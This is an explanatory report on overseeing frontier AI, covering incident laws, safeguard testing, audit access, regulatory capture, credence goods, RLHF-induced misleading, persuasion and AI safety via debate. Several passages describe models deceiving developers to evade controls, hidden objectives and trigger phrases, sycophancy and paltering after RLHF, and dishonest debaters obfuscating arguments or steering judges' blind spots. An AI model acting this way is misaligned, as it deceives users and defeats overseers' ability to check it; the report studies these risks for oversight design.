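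A reporting law's definition of an incident matters as much as its deadline. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws mostly count an event as an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, though they also cover models that deceive their developers to get around controls. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting in California. It injured nobody and began during an evaluation. The state's attorney general had to investigate to learn the number of incidents alleged in the lawsuit against OpenAI.

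The UK and US governments also have institutes that test models. The UK AI Security Institute has worked mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although the effort required had grown. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a general way around the safeguards rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. This is a useful measure of developers' progress, made by a team that does not sell AI models, but it covers only one kind of safeguard.

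The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an intruder could combine with another attack to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. OpenAI wanted to know about these flaws, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would respond to a finding that a profitable model should not go on sale.

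*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would make federal testing compulsory. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
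| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for unintended actions, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Developers may release several generations of models in that time.

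People who want strict oversight disagree about whether government evaluators or private verifiers should do the checking. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers could keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five leading developers. It also warns that the strength of any pre-release testing requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity to test.

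Competition between verifiers could improve their methods if the regulator chooses among them. If the developers choose, verifiers may compete to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done.

### How deep does an auditor need to look?

An auditor can answer some questions well just by sending queries to a model, without seeing inside it. Suppose she wants to know whether a hiring tool recommends men more often than women. If she submits 1,000 applications from each group and the tool recommends about half of them, her estimate of the gap will be within about 4.4 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. With 10,000 from each group, it will be within 1.4 points.

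Queries are a poor way to find rare or hidden behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a particular six-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10²⁴ possible phrases, so random queries will practically never hit the right one, but someone reading the training data might notice it in an afternoon.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Common failures, differences between groups | Rare triggers, a model that behaves better during tests |
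| Weights and internal activity | Signs of deception or hidden aims, effects of further training | Why the developer made its choices |
| Training data and records | Where a behaviour came from, which tests the developer ran | Risks that nobody recorded |
| Internal documents and staff interviews | What managers knew, which warnings they rejected | Flaws that nobody at the company has noticed |

(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Its internal activity is the set of intermediate values it computes while producing an answer.)

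An Anthropic exercise published in 2025 tested the value of deeper access to a model. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could partly reflect its skill or luck.

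Goyal and colleagues varied access more systematically, training small neural networks as auditors and changing how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could use and how large the auditor was. For measuring unfairness between groups, more queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access. For detecting whether a developer had replaced the model's real answer with another, access to the model's internal activity was decisive. For detecting lies by large language models, some access to internal activity was crucial, but deeper access added little.

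More access did not always help the auditor detect kinds of lies it had not trained on. A regulator should therefore match access to the question it wants answered, and can sometimes accept more queries and computing power instead of access the developer refuses to give. But the auditors in this study learned from examples that the researchers had already labelled as honest or dishonest, and nobody can supply such labels for the most worrying behaviour of a new model.

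Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Such an investigation may answer all seven questions correctly and still miss the most important fact, because the company being investigated helped choose the questions.

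*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors at least be able to query the model extensively. For stronger assurance, they would usually need access to its weights or internal activity, or the ability to retrain it. The paper also recommends that they see incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and records of computing power, and interview staff about matters the documents leave out. It ranks audits by level of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief check from one designed to withstand deception.

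Developers have good reason to worry about this much access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and auditors may later work for a competitor. The proposal therefore calls for secure access as well as deep access. An auditor can examine the weights on the developer's premises without taking a copy, but she then depends on the developer's equipment and needs a way to confirm that she is examining the right model.

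### Who watches the regulator?

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics of AI regulation argue that capture is especially likely in AI, because developers employ most of the experts, hold most of the evidence and have money for lobbying. An agency that approves whatever developers submit could be worse than none, since its approval would reassure people who might otherwise be careful.

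Regulatory capture can start before an agency exists. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act at the time and could have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Lawmakers do need technical advice from developers, but they can get a second opinion from people who don't sell AI models.

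The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that regulatory capture is not inevitable. The same auditors became much more honest when the plants stopped choosing and paying them. But those auditors were private contractors, and a government agency can become lenient even if it never depends on a firm's fees.

Many American banks have a state and a federal supervisor who take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. In 2014 Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors examining the same banks. State supervisors seemed to worry more about the local economy, and the researchers found no evidence that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The difference does not prove that the federal ratings were more accurate, though states with more lenient supervisors had higher rates of bank failure.

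A national AI regulator could feel similar pressure if the government sees the country's leading developers as important to the economy or to competition with China. Secure pay would not remove that pressure. Alternating examiners from agencies with different loyalties might at least expose it, because someone would ask why a model passed one month and failed the next.

Evaluators stationed inside a company face more personal pressure, because they spend their days with the people whose work they judge. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at power plants, deals with this by limiting how long they stay at one site, traditionally to seven years. AI evaluators might need to move sooner, because there are few companies and many job offers. A separate team could also repeat a random sample of their tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

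## What protects a user who cannot judge the product?

Courts and regulators can order tests, but a user usually sees only the system's answer. This makes the system what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repair is a standard example. A mechanic can replace parts that still work (overtreatment), do too little to fix the fault (undertreatment), or bill for a filter he never fitted (overcharging). The owner knows the repair failed if the car still won't start, but she can't tell from a running car whether it needed everything on the bill.

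Legal or medical answers from an AI system can be even harder to judge. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she can recover her deposit, and it wrongly tells her she has no claim. She drops the matter, and nothing reveals the mistake. A patient who takes an unnecessary supplement on a chatbot's advice and then recovers may conclude that the advice was good. By contrast, the Florida pastor who is suing OpenAI had a medical emergency that made him question what he had read.

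### Four protections in a laboratory market

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested four possible protections with 936 students. In each of 16 rounds, sellers posted one price for a minor repair and another for a major one. Buyers were equally likely to need either, and decided whether to buy without knowing which. The seller then learned what the buyer needed and chose which repair to provide and which of the two prices to charge. A minor repair cost the seller 2 points and a major one 6. A repair was worth 10 points to the buyer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

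Liability required sellers to provide a repair that solved the problem, and verifiability required them to charge for the repair they had done. The experimenters also varied whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds (reputation) and whether they could choose among four sellers (competition). The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved. The figures in brackets show the share of buyers needing a major repair who got only a minor one, which liability made impossible.

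| Rule for sellers | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18% (53%) | 27% (56%) | 13% (73%) | 14% (64%) |
| Verifiability | 16% (60%) | 30% (38%) | 34% (53%) | 46% (36%) |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Theory predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability. A seller could attract buyers by charging 6 points for a minor repair and 10 for a major one, which earns him 4 points on either and removes any reason to cheat. But sellers rarely set equal margins. Their most common prices were 6 and 8, which earn 4 points on a minor repair and 2 on a major one. A chatbot subscription can create a similar incentive, because the fee is fixed while a more careful answer uses more computing power.

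Competition without liability lowered prices and increased trade, but buyers could compare sellers only on price, not honesty. Where liability was the only rule, sellers still overcharged in 66% to 75% of the cases where they could. In the basic market, buyers protected by liability paid more than buyers without any protection but earned twice as much, because their repairs worked. The unprotected buyers earned 1 point a round on average and would have done better not to trade.

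The experiment favoured buyers more than the market for AI answers does, in two ways. Liability was automatic, whereas a real user has to bring a claim, even with the help of the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Buyers also learned after every round whether their repair had worked. The tenant never gets that feedback, so a developer's reputation should protect her even less than reputation protected the students.

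*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated a similar market with language models as buyers and sellers. Under liability, every buyer entered the market, but the sellers overcharged unless the researchers had given them a preference for fair outcomes. A real AI seller's preferences would depend on the company that trained or instructed it.

Sellers outside the laboratory also take advantage of ignorance. *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) describes an experiment in which undercover passengers took 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, Greeks from elsewhere or foreigners. Most drivers were honest, but those who cheated chose the passengers least likely to notice. Drivers hardly ever took the locals on detours, but often took the others. They overcharged about 20% of the foreigners, compared with about 5% of the Greek passengers, who presumably knew how fares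 worked.

### Does training for approval teach models to mislead?

Chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the chatbot is trained to score well with that model. If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, training can reward the chatbot for sounding right even when it is wrong.

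In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people could judge models' answers to questions about long stories and their solutions to programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program. After RLHF, the share of answers they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models had become barely more accurate. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers.

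| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stories, model of judgments on this task | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, model of general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

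Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer. The model that scored the answers was never given the story. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation.

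Wen and colleagues' evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but that is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, in which developers try to give the model the information it needs. It is better evidence about training where nobody can check the answer, because a model can then improve its score only by being more persuasive. Users give this kind of feedback when they click "thumbs up" on legal advice they cannot assess. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has already led real products to mislead people.

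Other studies point to the same risk. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also made misleading language more common, including paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can make a model agree with users more. If raters prefer answers that accept their premises, the scoring model learns to reward agreement, even when a premise is false.

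### Hearing only one side

A persuasive adviser is a particular problem for a user who hears nobody else. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had paid time to prepare. Talking with a typical debater raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems' effect was 4.6 points larger.

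The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, the systems made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and listeners' belief that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05, where zero means no relationship.

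These conversations were about political opinions, so they do not show how often people accept a wrong medical or legal answer. The AI systems were also instructed to persuade, while a chatbot answering a tenant's question normally is not. But greater persuasive skill helps users only if it increases their acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that does little to protect someone who acts on advice the same day.

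### Do explanations help?

Developers often show users an explanation with the answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and showed each participant one kind of explanation. The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy that the paper reports.

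| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The one-sided argument made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Showing arguments for and against was the only format that clearly lowered the acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. But each format had just 25 participants, who judged four wrong answers each, so a difference of six percentage points could easily be chance.

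Explanations did better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the American law-school admission test. Participants got 48.5% right when they saw only the AI's prediction and 72.5% when they also saw a language model's explanation. They also corrected more of the AI's mistakes, though still fewer than half. A careful reader can check these explanations against the question, which supplies the necessary facts, whereas the tenant would have to know housing law to check an explanation.

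Links to sources give users something to check. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. But according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), few people inspect the sources. Signs that the model is uncertain can also help people notice unreliable advice, if the model is uncertain when it is wrong.

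### Test scores and documentation

Published benchmark scores, which are results on standard sets of questions, can help a user choose a model. But developers can choose which scores to publish. Suppose two equally good models take ten tests, and chance decides which does better on each. Each model will win about five, and each developer can publish true scores from only the tests its model won.

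Even a complete set of scores gives only averages, so a user can't tell from them whether a particular answer is wrong. Better models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, compared seven models on five benchmarks by how well readers could use their explanations to tell right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to do worst, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. The readers were AI models, whose judgments agreed only moderately with those of 19 students in a separate check.

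A user may be safer with a more accurate model even if they catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If one model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and the user catches half, ten mistakes get through. If another gets five in 100 wrong and the user catches only one, four get through. The danger is that the user sees a good score and stops checking.

Model documentation can tell users what a system is for and where it tends to fail. *PaperTrail* lists such documentation as one way to help people trust a model appropriately, but the experiments it describes tested other aids, such as sources and warnings. So far, specialists have benefited most clearly. The Midas Project could see that OpenAI's system cards lacked the promised risk tiers, but that would not have helped the tenant judge her answer.

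### A second opinion from a rival

Asking another expert did not help in a test of German computer repair shops. For *On the value of second opinions* (2021), Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues had undercover customers take computers with faulty memory to 103 shops, and some customers mentioned another shop's diagnosis. Shops repaired 76% of the computers when customers mentioned no earlier diagnosis and 74% when they did, but the average price of a successful repair rose from €189 to €228. Bindra and colleagues suggest that shops may have expected a customer on a second visit to accept whatever they offered. They also cite a laboratory experiment in which second opinions made the market more efficient.

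Chatbot users can easily get a second opinion from another model. It is sensible to withhold the first answer, because a model that tends to agree with its user may repeat a mistake in the question. But rival models can make the same mistake independently of what the user tells them. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. On seven of those questions, at least 36 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers.

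A user who compares two models' answers will not catch a mistake if both models make it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that this happened more with more accurate models. In one comparison, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions that both missed, although the companies had disclosed no direct link. These models are now old, but *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to measure the problem in newer ones. It counts how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one is wrong.

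Suppose a model gets ten answers in 100 wrong, and a rival repeats five of those mistakes. A user who compares their answers will see them disagree on only the other five. Like a juror hearing two experts disagree, she can't judge which is right, but she can treat the disagreement as a reason to ask a lawyer or a doctor.

### Who needs to understand the system?

| Protection | What the user has to do |
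|---|---|
| Explanation | Find the flaw in it |
| Links to sources | Open them and compare them with the answer |
| Scores and documentation | Judge whether they apply to her question |
| Rival model | Notice a disagreement, then find someone to settle it |
| Liability | Suspect that the answer harmed her, and bring a claim |
| Independent checks of answers | Nothing |

A user can hold a developer liable without understanding the model, because a court can rely on experts, but she has to realise that something went wrong. If 100 users suffer similar losses from bad answers and only five discover the cause, the developer pays for just 5% of the harm, even when all five win full compensation. Making proof easier in court would not help the other 95, because they do not know they have a claim.

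Independent checks could find mistakes that no user notices. A regulator could have lawyers and doctors grade a random sample of a chatbot's answers, as engineers re-checked pollution readings in Gujarat. To avoid reading private conversations, it could send its own questions through ordinary accounts. The developer would find it harder to identify the inspectors and give them special treatment, just as the Athens taxi drivers could not tell which passengers were recording the fare.

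## How is debate between AI systems meant to help a weaker judge?

In a debate, an AI system wins by finding mistakes in its opponent's answer. A user who puts the same question to two rival chatbots may get different answers, but neither chatbot has looked for mistakes in the other's. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two models argue, a person picks the winner, and training reinforces the winning behaviour. After training, the model can answer users without a debate.

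### The rules of debate and consultancy

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides who won. One debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the rules don't force either of them to lie.

Irving and colleagues imagine two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, advising someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to check one fact about passports instead of comparing every destination. If Alice had switched to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali had already beaten her first answer.

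Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, also compares debate with a judge who answers alone.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Two informed models | One informed model, whose answer may be wrong |
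| What the judge does | Reads both sides and picks a winner | Asks questions, then accepts or rejects the answer |
| Who gains | The winner, at the loser's expense | The consultant, if the judge accepts its answer |
| Who looks for flaws | The opponent and the judge | Only the judge |

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Unlike the parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model, who could not forge evidence, AI debaters can assert anything, so the method depends on how easily an opponent can expose a false statement. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question.

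### Why a judge who checks little can decide a lot

Someone who has just learned the rules of the board game Go cannot tell which side is winning halfway through a game. But if two perfect players finish the game, the beginner can count the score, and the winner must have had the better position. The position was winning because of how an enormous number of possible continuations would play out, but the beginner has to look at only one. Similarly, a debate with 20 turns and ten possible statements at each turn could go 10²⁰ ways, and the judge reads only one.

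Computer scientists call a method or a check quick if the time it takes grows only moderately as the question gets longer. A judge working alone can decide questions that have a quick method. If an adviser gives her a solution, she can also decide questions whose solutions are quick to check, as with the cubic equation. If an opponent can then reply, she can find out whether a proposal survives every objection. Irving and colleagues show that with enough turns and two perfect debaters, she can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins from a given Go position when the number of moves is limited.

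The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes in her quick checks. It also requires the debaters to commit to their answers first. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue over a handwritten digit that the judge, another program, could not see. The programs revealed six pixels in total. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate.

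### Halving a disagreement

A clear example is a customer with a slow computer who pays two companies to run the same long calculation and gets different results. *Refereed Delegation of Computation* (Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, 2013) shows that if at least one company is honest, the customer can find out which result is right without repeating the calculation.

Suppose the calculation has 1,048,576 steps. The customer, acting as judge, asks both companies for their results after step 524,288. If the results match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. She then asks about the midpoint of that half. Because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, halving the disputed stretch 20 times leaves a single step. The companies agree on what went into it and disagree on what came out, so she carries out that step herself. A calculation of a billion steps would need ten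 more halvings.

An eight-step calculation shows how this works. It starts from 1, and each step doubles the number and adds one. The rows list the figures in the order the judge learns them.

| After step | Company A | Company B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 511 | 503 |
| 4 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 127 | 125 |
| 5 | 63 | 63 |

Only step 6 is left. The judge doubles 63, adds one and gets 127, so company B is wrong.

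Halving works because the companies agree on the starting point and the list of steps, every step has exactly one right result, the judge can carry out any one of them, and one company did the work honestly. Irving and colleagues point out that halving fails if the steps involve chance. A dishonest debater could pick the chance outcomes so that every step looks plausible, even though the final result is extremely unlikely. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the parties would have to fix the random numbers beforehand.

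Once those numbers are fixed, halving could settle whether a particular version of a chatbot gave a particular answer. But a dispute over whether the chatbot is safe lacks most of what halving needs.

| What halving needs | In a dispute over whether a chatbot is safe |
|---|---|
| An agreed starting point and list of steps | The sides disagree about which evidence matters and how it supports a conclusion |
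| One right result for each step | "Safe" has no exact definition, and specialists weigh the same test results differently |
| A last step the judge can check | The last step may be a judgement, such as whether a reply would feed someone's delusion |
| One honest party that did the work | Even an honest side may not know how the model behaves in new situations |

### Vague words and hidden flaws

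In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described problems that arose when people debated under rules like these. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or making arguments whose flaws were hard to find, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

In the chatbot suit, a debater defending the update might say that the developer tested it on "long" conversations. If the opponent asks for proof, the debater could define "long" as more than 20 messages, which the test records support. If the opponent points out that the harmful conversation ran to 300 messages, the debater could say that "long" includes conversations of that length too. Each reply sounds reasonable when the judge hears it.

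Barnes and Christiano's remedy was a form of cross-examination that requires saving and restarting an AI system. The opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. That copy has not seen the later exchange, so it has to say what "long" means without knowing which meaning will help its case. UK AISI notes that experiments with human debaters cannot fully reproduce this, because nobody can save a person's state of mind.

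In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle harder questions. UK AISI notes that it would let debaters with unlimited computing power handle any question in NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are far too long for a judge to read. The judge can instead ask saved copies of the debaters about parts of a proof and check that their answers agree.

Cross-examination does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, where a long argument is wrong somewhere but nobody can efficiently point to the flawed step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. With a standard test, both debaters can quickly learn that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal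 the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but not which. He picks one part to challenge, she divides it into ten again, and after a few rounds they almost certainly reach a range where she is right. Bob then loses, although both debaters knew that her original claim was false.

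The judge cannot believe Bob just because he says there must be a flaw somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post, sets out the hopeful assumption that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. Alice's argument has such an explanation, because either factor would refute it, but the debaters cannot find either one. Irving thinks later experiments have been too small or otherwise too weak to detect this problem, so its absence from their results is not reassuring.

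### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, offered the first solution in 2023. Alice has to write out her full argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then point to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that one. The paper proves that the honest side wins on average even if it can use only a moderate amount of computing.

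Alice's trick with the prime number no longer works, because she would have to write out every division, and there are far too many. But many honest arguments are also too long to write out in full. A model defending a large piece of software would need to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate avoids writing everything out by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, does not have to find the flaw and only says how likely each claim is to be true. The moves are:

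1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
4. The rules work out what these new probabilities imply for the original claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
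5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat moves 2 to 4 for it.
6. When a subclaim is simple enough, the human judge decides it, and Alice gains or loses by comparing the judge's answer with Bob's figure.

The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can make up for any earlier losses. She also earns a small reward at the start if Bob's estimate favours her answer.

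Suppose Alice has split a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to pick one to challenge and would lose 99 times out of 100. Now he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. If Alice bets that his figure is too low, she will gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other. On average she gains nothing, so she no longer benefits from hiding a flaw from herself as well as from Bob.

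An honest Alice can lose under the same rules. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and her conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so she can win very little by exposing him. Her sound argument can't be distinguished from the obfuscated one under these rules, so both are rejected.

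Alice therefore needs an argument that small errors cannot overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The argument with 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, so if each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 100% chance of being wrong.

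An argument from many separate studies can be much more stable. Suppose 66 of 99 studies find that a drug works, and the judge accepts whatever most of them find. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to change the result. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least 17 are wrong is at most about 4%, even if their errors tend to occur together. Here ρ is about 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can counter a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable, with not much more computing power than she uses. For an honest Alice to succeed, her argument must be stable and she must know the answers to her subclaims. The proof allows only a few subclaims per round, because its upper bound on Bob's computation grows more than eightfold with each extra one. It also guarantees good results only on average, not on every question.

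The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. UK AISI's agenda describes the protocol as untested in experiments and suggests trying it with human participants.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) introduced another protocol in October. One debater, Alice, says which subclaims are true. The other, Bob, either wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim to challenge. If Alice falsely claims that most of 99 studies support her and points to 66, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she points to only 50, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob wins by showing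 that.

If ρ is 4 at every level and the argument is three levels deep, Bob catches a dishonest Alice in at least one of every 64 debates on average, so about 200 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her. Checking everything could mean examining about 970,000 (99³) final claims. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol works for each question individually, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement only as a source of answers to questions.

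Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so neither protocol suits them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest. An argument about whether a chatbot is safe may be stable if it draws on many kinds of evidence, but not if it rests on one monitoring system never failing.

### When the judge has blind spots

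All these guarantees depend on the judge usually getting the final, simplest question right. Random mistakes are manageable because several people can answer the same question. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, argues that debaters can steer towards questions the judge tends to get wrong (Voudouris, 2026, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*).

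Suppose a judge gets 95% of final questions right, and a dishonest debater can end the debate on any one of 20 questions. If her mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance she would get at least one of the 20 wrong. A debater who can predict her mistake will win those debates, even though her record looks excellent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same danger in AI-written safety research, where training could concentrate mistakes in the places human reviewers are least likely to check properly.

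People have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, fallacies or a trick of emphasis. These tactics moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic swayed at least one AI judge, so typical attempts might work less well. But they also told the debaters which tactics to use, and a model trained to win might discover better ones.

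In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving proposed a partial defence. It assumes that the judge is wrong on only a small share of questions, say 1%, but that nobody knows which. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may replace the judge's answers with his own on any questions he chooses, up to 1% of the total. Alice can then win only if her argument survives Bob's changes, which it may do if it has several separate lines of support but not if it depends on a single judgement.

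Bob could cheat by changing which answers he rejects as the debate goes on. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start and ask Cliff about each question separately, restarting him every time. The organisers can also ask Cliff a random sample of questions to check that he does not reject too many. A remaining difficulty is that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance.

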